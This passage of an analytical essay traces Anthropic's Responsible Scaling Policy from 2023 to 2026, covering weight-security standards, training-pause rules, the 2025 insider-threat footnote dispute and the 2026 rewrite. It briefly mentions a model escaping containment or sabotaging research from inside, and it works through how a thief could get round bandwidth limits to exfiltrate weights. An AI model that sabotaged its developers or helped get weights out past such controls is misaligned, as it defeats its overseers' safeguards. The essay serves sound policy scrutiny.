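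- It left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or through compromised insiders. It also left out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can exploit flaws nobody else knows about.

Anthropic justified the exclusions by saying further tests should confirm that the model would not make these groups meaningfully more dangerous. This is plausible for CBRN-3, because a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from help aimed at beginners, but much less plausible for AI R&D-4.

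To show that it met the standard, Anthropic had to satisfy four requirements:

1. **Threat modelling.** Staff would work out who might attack, what they would want and how they could reach it, and plan how to keep this analysis up to date.
2. **Security frameworks.** The company would follow established industry standards on access to the weights, trusted software and hardware, monitoring, and traps for intruders. It expected this to take roughly 5–10% of its employees.
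3. **Audits.** It would develop plans to audit its security and report the findings to management. It expected the audits to include independent checks and attacks by well-known outside testers.
4. **Outside systems.** It would document how models running on a partner's computers met the same criteria.

At a company of 1,000 people, the staffing figure means 50 to 100 security staff. Meeting it would have required little change at Anthropic, which, as Stein-Perlman noted, had reported in May 2024 that around 8% of its staff already worked on security or related areas. The figure also measures effort rather than how well the weights are protected, since 100 people can still overlook an unguarded copy.

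The policy no longer included most of the specific measures in version 1.0's appendix. Anthropic instead published 17 groups of planned controls on its website and called them non-binding. For example, nobody would have standing high-level access to the weights. An employee would need a reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware key to get temporary access. The company would also plant fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices. It said many of these controls were already in place.

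### Isolation and deletion

If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures. These had to give "the same level of assurance" as the full standard but be quicker or simpler to put in place. A small isolated network fits that description, because securing one network is much easier than securing a whole company. It would suit a research model better than a popular product, which has to run on many servers that customers can reach.

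Anthropic set no time limit on interim measures. In the comments on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one reader argued that the company could use them more or less indefinitely if the full standard turned out to be unachievable. For stored weights, this matters less than it might seem, because a network that really gives the same protection keeps thieves out for as long as it runs. On a plain reading of the policy, isolating one model's weights also did not allow Anthropic to resume training others. The policy was weaker on oversight, since the same two executives would judge whether the protection was equal and no separate audit was required.

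If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights. This was stricter than the old policy, under which executives would have met to decide whether the danger justified deletion. If a model in use lacked only the deployment safeguards, Anthropic would withdraw it, offer customers a less capable one, and bring the original back once the safeguards were ready.

### When a training run stops

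Anthropic would monitor each model in pretraining and pause training if its effective compute reached that of the model that needed ASL-3 security. Training could resume only after Anthropic had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard and established that it was sufficient for the new model, so meeting ASL-3 would not be enough if the new model needed ASL-4 security.

Suppose Model A triggers the rule at 100 units of effective compute, and Anthropic plans to train Model B to 400 units. Model B matches Model A at 100 units, a quarter of the way through its run, and training must stop there unless the security work is finished. If the run adds effective compute at a steady rate and is planned to take 120 days, it reaches that point on day 30. If the security work takes until day 90, the run is delayed by 60 days.

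A run planned to use twice Model A's effective compute would stop halfway through, and one planned to use ten times as much would stop a tenth of the way through. A run that stayed below Model A's level would not stop, so Anthropic could have continued to train smaller models.

With better methods, a model reaches the stopping point using less computing power. If Model B's methods make each unit of computing power twice as effective as Model A's, Model B reaches the stopping point with half the computing power Model A needed.

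But the rule had no safety margin. Model A already needs ASL-3 security, so by the time Model B's run stops, the company has a second model that is about as dangerous. The pause prevents the company from making anything more dangerous, but Model B's latest checkpoint presumably needs isolation or deletion too.

Anthropic also planned to measure effective compute during pretraining. A model with less pretraining but much more reinforcement learning could therefore become more dangerous than Model A without reaching the limit. Anthropic's promise not to train comparable or more capable models would still have applied in principle, and the six-monthly assessments might have detected such a model. But the gap mattered more from 2025, when developers began to get more of their gains from post-training.

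### Security alone is enough to continue training

In a footnote to the pause rule, Anthropic wrote that meeting the ASL-3 Security Standard was sufficient to continue training "regardless of whether the ASL-3 Deployment Standard is satisfied". Anthropic could therefore finish training Model B if its security was ready but its misuse filters were not, and would only have to delay the model's release. Without that security, the run would stop on day 30 even if the filters were ready.

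This follows from version 1.0's distinction between the risks of possessing a model and the risks of letting people use it.

The footnote also meant that the pause depended only on protection against theft. Version 1.0 used the term "containment", which in principle included preventing a model from escaping by itself. Stein-Perlman observed that version 2.0 was only about security and barely mentioned escape, though he added that the old ASL-3 measures had hardly dealt with it either. Under the new rule, Anthropic could have continued training a model with open connections to outside systems, as long as the weights were well protected against theft.

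The policy had a similar gap at the AI R&D-4 threshold. For a model that reached it, version 2.1 required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. The pause rule covered only the security requirement, so a missing or unconvincing case would not clearly have stopped training.

### Who decided and who was told

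The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions on thresholds and security. With the new policy, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of either the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive.

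The two executives would tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about any interim measures, and about any decision to proceed with training and deployment before acting on it. They would re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. Most staff would see redacted summaries of the reports behind these decisions. Anthropic would notify part of the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection.

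The public would learn less. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports when it released a model, but it did not promise to announce a pause. If it continued training without a public release, it expected to share the test details with the government instead.

One commenter on the new policy complained that the trigger now depended on the personal judgement of Amodei and Kaplan, and that a chief executive has a strong incentive to release models. Another replied that the executives could only approve or reject a case that staff had already made. The first commenter then withdrew part of the complaint, but still thought the triggers had become more subjective. That seems right, because version 1.0 included a test for autonomous abilities with a pass mark of half the tasks, and version 2.0 had no equivalent.

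### The lapses Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported the company's first review of how well it had followed version 1.0. The review found a few cases in which Anthropic had not met "the full letter of its requirements", and the company gave details on its website:

- It completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
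- It replaced the sample tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without amending the policy, which the old wording arguably required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
- In one area, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to provide the promised sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial, and staff used the time to improve the tests. The last two lapses matter more for a condition on training. A test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability triggers too late, and the buffer made it safe to keep training while the tests ran. Anthropic admitted that, with its techniques, it could not confidently predict the size of the buffer it had promised.

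The company thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities. Stein-Perlman disagreed, quoting an earlier evaluation report in which Anthropic's testers expected that they had substantially underestimated Claude 3. He accepted that the models were unlikely to have crossed a threshold. An Anthropic employee replied that the underestimate had been significant but the models were still a long way from the thresholds. That distance was reassuring in 2024, but the same mistake would be much more serious with a model close to a threshold.

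The change to the autonomy test caused a longer argument. Stein-Perlman at first accused Anthropic of treating its actual ASL-3 threshold as only a warning line, but he retracted this after other readers went through the old text. One of them still thought the warning test was poor, because five tasks are too few. A model that could do half of all such tasks would have needed ASL-3, but on five chosen at random it would have a 50% chance (16 ÷ 32) of passing two or fewer and so missing the pass mark.

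Anthropic's list omitted another broken promise. In version 1.0, Anthropic said it would publish a fuller list of its security measures after RAND's report on weight security came out. RAND published the report in May 2024, but a comment under Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that Anthropic had still not published the list by October. Anthropic had set no deadline, and the planned controls it published with version 2.0 partly made up for the missing security list.

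### Weaker or only more exact

Version 2.0 made the consequences of poor security clearer and in places stricter. It set a fixed order of steps for existing weights and a measurable point at which a training run had to stop. It also named the attackers Anthropic meant to keep out. Stein-Perlman initially disliked the loss of specific security measures, then changed his mind. He reasoned that nobody knew which measures would work best, so promising particular ones could waste effort. But he thought a strong version of the new approach would need external auditing, and version 2.0 left the decision to the two executives.

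Version 2.0 also made those consequences harder to trigger. Under version 1.0, a model that passed the test of autonomous abilities needed ASL-3 security. Under version 2.0, this level of ability was only a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would do more tests and aim to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready. Anthropic said it had set the old threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3. That may well have been correct, but the change removed a trigger that models were approaching.

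Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer and doubled the interval between routine tests from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval led staff to rush the tests instead of improving them. Anthropic had previously promised to make theft expensive even for states, but the new policy does not cover theft by states that target the company.

Two changes made a pause less likely or harder to carry out. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to define ASL-4 before continuing to train a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests, so an unfinished definition alone could have stopped a run. Anthropic dropped this requirement in version 2.1, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive neatly grouped in levels. Anthropic also dropped its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It would instead run practice exercises and warn "internal stakeholders" that pauses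 were possible, neither of which would cover the cost of a pause.

The exception for emergencies became much broader. The first policy let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, whereas from version 2.0 it could do so if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also no longer had to consult governments first. Williams and Freund wrote in 2026 that this exception made the promise to pause conditional. Separately, they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

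Stein-Perlman accepted the idea behind the clause but not Anthropic's reason for it, which was that the company would add little to the risk. That reason suits a company that stays behind the leaders, but one that wants to win the race because it trusts itself more than its rivals may add a lot of risk, and would have to argue that the alternative is worse. He wanted any company that used such a clause to say publicly how many deaths a year it expected to cause.

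## The ASL-3 Security Standard is put to use (May 2025)

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3 safeguards. Staff could not show that the model fell well short of the CBRN-3 weapons threshold, so the second policy required Anthropic to treat the model as though it had crossed that threshold. The company reported no pause in training. It had started the security work before knowing whether any model would need it, as it had hoped to do since 2023. But eight days before the release Anthropic had narrowed the security standard, and outsiders could not check whether the company met either version.

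### A precaution

Anthropic had released its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already improved on some tests related to biological weapons, under ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to give its next top model the stronger safeguards even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards in place early and expected to need practice running them.

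Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on tests that stand in for weapons work, such as tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it was better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, improved less and did not come close to the threshold.

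Anthropic was still testing Opus 4 when it released the model. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4 but not for ASL-3, and might still have returned the model to ASL-2. Models near a threshold take longer to assess, so a company that waited for a firm answer before strengthening its safeguards could sell a dangerous model for months under weak ones. Anthropic's policy instead required the stronger safeguards until the company could show they were unnecessary, so it released Opus 4 under ASL-3.

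### The controls Anthropic named

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Its staff had identified six kinds of attack to defend against: hacking employees' devices, tampering with suppliers, physical break-ins and coercion, breaking into cloud systems, turning limited access into wider access, and moving the data out. The report highlights four of the new controls:

- An automated system enforces the second-person approval for access to the weights that Anthropic had planned in October 2024.
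- Company devices run only approved software. Together with monitoring software, this blocks "less sophisticated malware".
- Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers, and every change needs a cryptographic signature. Claude helps to review routine changes.
- Limits on outgoing bandwidth slow the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights.

Anthropic described the first three as good practice at other security-conscious companies and only the bandwidth limits as experimental.

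To assess the controls, staff modelled the threats, outside partners checked the threat modelling, and testers simulated attacks. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested what Anthropic called important improvements. A table in the published report matches the measures to each requirement of the standard. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of employees worked in security and related roles, just inside the 5–10% it had expected to need. A year earlier it had put the figure at around 8%, so the share seems to have fallen, though the two figures may not count the same jobs.

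Anthropic did not publish the details that an outsider would need to judge the result, including the audit reports, the bandwidth limit it had set, and the number of employees who could access the weights. It also kept its weapons scenarios secret to avoid encouraging anyone to try them, which is reasonable.

Anthropic's list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some staff or systems were still exempt from some controls on the day of activation. These exemptions may have been trivial, or one may have covered a server that held a copy of the weights. Anthropic wrote that it believed its safeguards against misuse met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. It was more guarded about weight security, calling the implementation a good first step.

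### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

As with RAND's hardware limits, the protection comes from how long copying takes. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. At one gigabit per second, a thief can copy them overnight, in about four and a half hours. At ten megabits per second, copying takes about eighteen and a half days, so security staff have that long to notice and block the traffic.

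The rate limit is useful only if someone is monitoring transfers. A thief could copy the weights at a tenth of the permitted rate to try to avoid notice, but the copy would then take about 185 days. At the pace Raschka measured in late 2026, free open-weight models would have caught up with an already released model by then.

A thief can also cut the transfer from eighteen and a half days to under five by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes, which makes the model slightly worse. If the network has ten exits, each with its own limit of ten megabits per second, a thief who uses all ten needs less than two days. So the limit has to apply to the combined flow from every place that holds a copy.

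Several kinds of theft get around the limit. A person can walk out with a storage drive. A thief can take a copy from one of the cloud companies that are given the complete model to run for customers. An administrator who controls the limit can raise it. An intruder who only wants to use the model can run it on Anthropic's own machines and send out only the answers. The limit also doesn't protect training methods, because a few pages of notes take a fraction of a second to send.

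Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It expected the permitted rates to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies they were not yet low enough in May 2025. The main benefit so far was that the limits had forced staff to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. Anthropic also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as preparation for that. RAND's scale calls for hardware limits of this kind only at SL4, so Anthropic had started early on a measure it would need later.

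### Whether any training stopped

Neither the announcement nor the longer report mentions a paused training run, an isolated network for Opus 4 or the deletion of any weights. Any of these may still have happened, because the policy did not require Anthropic to announce a pause. But the simplest explanation is that Anthropic finished the security work in time. Habryka had doubted in 2023 that the clause would ever stop a training run, and there was no sign that it did so at its first test.

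The published documents do not show whether the work was finished early enough. Anthropic activated ASL-3 "as part of launching Claude Opus 4", but the model existed before the launch, and Anthropic did not say when the new controls first covered its weights. The condition worked as intended if the controls were in place while the model was still in training, but if they were added only in the final week before release, the finished model had spent its whole testing period under ASL-2 security.

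### The change on insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May. It differed from the version of six weeks earlier in one footnote about theft by insiders.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the controls would mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
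| Definition of a sophisticated insider | None | Anyone who has access to systems that process the weights, or can request it for a limited time |

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because the definition depends on access to the relevant systems rather than on skill or planning. An engineer who can request an hour's access counts as a sophisticated insider even if they have little skill at theft, while an expert hacker in the sales department without such access counts as a basic one.

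The rule that a second person must approve access is aimed at the same engineers whom the new footnote excludes. Anthropic therefore still had a defence against them, but no longer had to show that it was good enough.

The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements (Greenblatt, 2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*). Nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered, but he guessed that it might be a large share of the technical staff.

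If so, the change also weakened protection against outsiders, who often break in through an employee's account. The standard still required keeping out criminal groups, but he doubted that a company could do this without also being secure against employees who misuse their own accounts.

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its policy before the change. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed it. If the company's controls already met the old standard, it had little reason to rewrite the standard that week. Greenblatt listed some innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or it might have found a problem in a late security review and then contained it. It might also have decided about Opus 4 only after 14 May, though that would have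 left very little time before the release.

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, it said the danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights added little to the risk. For the AI research threshold, the company was worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from the inside, which does not generally depend on anyone stealing weights.

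The argument about weapons is fairly good on the likelihood of theft but weak on its consequences. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but if a single employee posted the weights online, everyone would permanently have access to the model without its safeguards. And if theft adds as little to the danger at this threshold as the argument implies, it is hard to see why Anthropic should stop training over weak security there at all.

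The argument about AI research is even weaker, because it leaves out what a rival AI programme could do with a stolen model. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the lower standard at the weapons threshold, but he thought a model at the research threshold should require ASL-4 security.

The timing is suspicious but does not prove a breach. Anthropic published the new text with the changes marked, as its rules required, and Greenblatt gave it credit for that. He also thought that weaker security for Opus 4 was not very dangerous in itself and that most other companies had worse policies. But while Anthropic explained why the standard could leave out these insiders, it did not explain why it changed the footnote just before the release. In 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz still complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient".

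### The promise to define ASL-4 first

On the day of the release, Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, also accused Anthropic of dropping a promise from 2023. In version 1.0, Anthropic had said it would define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models any further. Obsolete pointed out that the company was now treating a model as ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson first told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" because the levels had referred only to safeguards since October 2024. After publication, the company added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote on a forum that the claim that ASL-4 was undefined was false, and named CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the thresholds. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both and published the results.

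Much of the dispute came from different uses of "define". Anthropic had defined the weapons threshold that would call for ASL-4 and tested for it, but had not said what ASL-4 security would consist of, beyond stopping theft by states. Hubinger's second example was also wrong under the policy's own table, which requires only ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4. That Anthropic's own staff could make this mistake suggests outsiders would struggle to tell capability thresholds from security standards.

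The 2023 promise covered thresholds and warning tests more clearly than safeguards, so Anthropic had kept part of it. Obsolete maintained that the current policy still lacked the detailed warning tests. In any case, Anthropic had formally withdrawn the promise on 31 March, less than two months before it would have applied, and recorded the withdrawal in the changelog at the back of the policy. The summary on its website mentioned only the replacement, a commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards.

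So Anthropic broke no promise that was still in force on 22 May, but a late definition could no longer stop a training run. The spokesperson rejected the idea that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, and pointed to its formal process for amendments. Anthropic had used that process to approve both this change and the one on insiders.

### Cloud providers

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka made a more specific accusation in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of its weights are in many of those companies' data centres. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered such a team to steal Claude, the team would have almost unlimited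 physical access to the machines. He believed that a competent team could then read the weights out of a machine's memory.

He did not think a theft of this kind was likely. He guessed a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attacker and, as far as he could tell, did not have it.

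Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for these partners. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka says Clinton then wrote to him that the May change on insiders dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, also said that the scenario lay outside the standard, because he counted people with authorised access at a partner company as insiders. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, and they had all taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated that the exclusion would cover 50 to 100 people on their reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's. Karnofsky thought the true number at the partners was much lower. He later said he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. Even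 after asking colleagues, he wasn't sure why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights" instead.

Six months after Anthropic adopted the footnote, it was still unclear whom it excluded. Its literal wording might exclude a data-centre technician who can touch the machines but is not authorised to see the weights. On Karnofsky's later reading, that technician is not a sophisticated insider, and the standard should cover them.

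People also disagreed about whether the attack would work. One commenter pointed out that Amazon's Nitro system gives no employee, however senior, a way to log in and read customers' data, and that the security consultancy NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps in it. Habryka replied that people with physical access to hardware have often defeated such protections. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need in order to prevent this, and took it as a sign that they did not yet meet those requirements. He was probably right about the hardware, since chip makers still did not claim such protection in 2026, but that doesn't really contradict NCC Group's review, which covered login controls.

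Karnofsky's main defence was that the standard was meant to guard against terrorists, and a theft by Microsoft would not help them much. He promised to press for clearer wording in the next version. He also concluded that including so much detail in the policy was probably a mistake, because nobody could know in advance which measures would matter most. That may be so, but Habryka could make his case only because the policy named corporate espionage teams, and outsiders could not have tested a vaguer promise.

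### How an outsider could check

Anthropic held several security certifications in May 2025, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. To get them, a company must show auditors that it has a working security programme and follows its own procedures. Thousands of ordinary companies hold these certifications. They are worth having, but they don't show whether a skilled criminal group could steal a two-terabyte file.

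Audits designed for the ASL-3 standard would be better evidence. But the policy only required Anthropic to develop plans for them, so the company could activate the standard before anyone outside had confirmed that the controls worked in daily use. Anthropic's report describes audits of an early design and continuing tests by outside experts, but gives no pass rates or list of faults. Outside raters of AI companies' security also have limited evidence, because they depend largely on what the companies publish.

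The ASL-3 report of May 2025 contained no outside review of weight security. Later that year, Anthropic did publish an outside review on another subject. It asked METR to review its assessment of the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work, and included METR's review in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

Anthropic strengthened its rules on outside review in 2026, after rewriting the policy. From 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has sections on how the company selects reviewers and what access they get. A reviewer can find gaps in the reasoning by reading a company's account of its security, but needs access to the systems to find an unguarded copy of the weights.

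A more direct test would be to let an outside team try to steal a dummy file as large as a real model. The company could publish the number of attempts and the results without revealing the methods. Even if ten independent attempts all failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 26%, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts, all of them failures. The result would also apply only to attackers no better than the testers, and only until the company next changed its systems.

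## Anthropic drops the precondition (February 2026)

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which no longer makes weight security a condition for training. The company no longer promises to isolate or delete the weights of a model it cannot protect, or to stop training models of similar or greater ability. It still promises to delay development in two situations, but both depend on what its competitors are doing and concern only models that can automate AI research.

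In October 2024 Anthropic summed up its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety and security measures. In the new policy, it separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what competitors do, from recommendations for the whole industry that it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

### Plans and recommendations

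Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), an April update that mostly clarified version 3.0, lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The security it recommends to the industry for these models is weaker, requiring precautions only against opportunistic theft.

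For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends stricter security for the industry than its own plan requires. If a model could help a well-supported team develop a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop ordinary operations by states. Its own plan is ASL-3 or better, applied to more uses of the model.

For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic again recommends security of about SL4, along with controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". In May 2025, it had excluded employees with access to the relevant systems from the threats its own security standard covered. Its own plan for such models is to run research projects on extreme security and to monitor its AI development closely.

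SL4 would not stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Anthropic responds that states and companies bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats. SL4, the recommended level, is therefore enough only if the most capable states join such a regime or never make stealing the weights a top priority.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
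|---|---|---|
| If a model needs security that Anthropic lacks | Isolate or delete the weights; stop training comparable or stronger models | No fixed response; a published explanation of why the benefits justify the risks |
| ASL-3 security | A condition for training | A plan |
| Security against states | ASL-4, which Anthropic would define before training a model that needed it | Roughly SL4, recommended for the whole industry |
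| Effect of careless rivals | Could excuse Anthropic from its duty | Can mean that Anthropic has no duty in the first place |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |

Even the ASL-3 plan is less binding than it looks. According to a footnote, the company's column summarizes commitments made elsewhere, including in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate page of public goals. There, Anthropic (2026) writes that it plans to maintain these protections but can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. If its security later falls short of what it has publicly described, the policy lets it report the change instead of reversing it.

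Anthropic also dropped the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, which had required ASL-3 security. This may change little in practice for now, since its strongest models already have ASL-3 protection because of the weapons risk.

### What remains of the duty to delay

The appendix on competitors describes three situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
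- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay development and release until it does.
- A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

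A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that is dangerous only because it helps people make weapons does not count as highly capable. Unlike the old policy, the new one would not require Anthropic to stop training comparable models if it discovered that its ASL-3 security had failed.

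Anthropic's third policy reverses the default set by its second, which required it to pause unless a rival's carelessness gave it a reason not to. Anthropic now has no duty to delay unless it is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are careful.

The most likely situation fits neither case. Suppose four companies are about to build highly capable models, and three of them have strong security. Anthropic is not clearly ahead and one competitor is careless, so Anthropic is not obliged to wait. The leading companies were so close in late 2026 that a clear lead would be hard to show. Evidence about every rival's security would be even harder to get, because companies keep most of the details secret. Anthropic accepts that it will often have too little information to know which situation it is in.

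Where the duty applies, it could be demanding, because a strong argument "along the lines of" the industry recommendations would presumably involve something like SL4. The duty covers development as well as release, so it keeps the old idea that some models are too dangerous to make without better protection.

After the rewrite, readers asked Anthropic whether it could still pause in other circumstances. In version 3.1, Anthropic wrote that it could, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It said this had also been true under version 3.0. The clarification creates no new duty, since a company can stop its own training run whether or not its policy mentions it.

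Under the new policy, both the board and the Trust must approve going ahead if Anthropic's case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway. The Trust had no such veto before. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, and say when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

### Higher thresholds in later versions

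Later updates made two of the thresholds harder to reach. Until version 3.3 in May 2026, the higher weapons threshold covered any model that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support. It now covers only models that can substitute for a kind of expertise that only a few hundred specialists in the world might have. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about.

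By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had also changed its test for whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. In April, it compared progress only with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Progress must now be double both that rate and the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models.

For example, suppose effective compute would normally grow 9-fold a year, and the fastest sustained growth so far was 15-fold a year. Doubling the normal pace means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 81-fold growth (9 × 9), while doubling the fastest pace means 225-fold growth (15 × 15). So growth of 100-fold in a year would have met the April test but not the July one.

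The change has a reasonable purpose, because an unusually good year for research could otherwise look like automation. But both remaining duties to delay depend on this threshold, so raising it makes them take effect later.

### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. The first was that tests of dangerous abilities were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

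Tests of research ability had the same problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate a junior researcher's work, but said this was becoming difficult to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR reviewed the company's first Risk Report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

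The tests were unclear, but the old policy already allowed for this. If staff could not rule out a dangerous ability, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards, as it did with Opus 4. Anthropic mainly complained that unclear results did little to persuade other companies and governments to act. This was disappointing for a policy meant to set an example, but Anthropic could still follow its own rule. The new policy depends on the same evidence, because Anthropic must still judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

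Its second reason was slow government action. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models needed the strictest safeguards, governments would help coordinate them. Governments had started to require published safety plans, but the political mood in Washington favoured competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level.

However, Anthropic had made its original promise in 2023, when no law required anything similar, partly to show governments what a rule could look like. This second reason has also weakened since February, because by November 2026 the White House had published an accord that, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), encouraged all leading developers to give outside evaluators deep access to their models.

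The third reason was that a company may be unable to reach the higher security levels alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. A company that had promised to train only after reaching such a level could have to stop indefinitely while competitors carried on.

But Anthropic had never promised SL5. Its policy required ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had defined only by the aim of stopping theft by states, and Anthropic could have set that level at SL4. It now recommends SL4 to the whole industry, even for models that automate AI research. RAND's statement about SL5 therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's next required step was infeasible.

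Anthropic anticipated part of this objection. It wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have violated the spirit of the policy. That is a fair reply to anyone who wanted a token standard, but it doesn't rule out a definition that was demanding and still achievable. Publishing one would have let outsiders judge whether the company could meet it.

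Anthropic's later findings are better evidence for the third reason. In May 2026 it reported that, after early discussions, it was sceptical about moving to isolated networks within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. Isolation is central to RAND's top two security levels. But Anthropic had accepted this difficulty when it made the original commitment, warning in 2023 that security against states would take years of planning and that a long pause might follow.

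The first and third reasons are stronger together. A company that can't rule out a dangerous ability, and can't build the security that ability would require, might have to stop for years over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. But these reasons support changing the rules only for the higher levels. Anthropic said it had implemented ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost, so they don't explain why weak ASL-3 security should no longer stop training.

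### Critics and defenders

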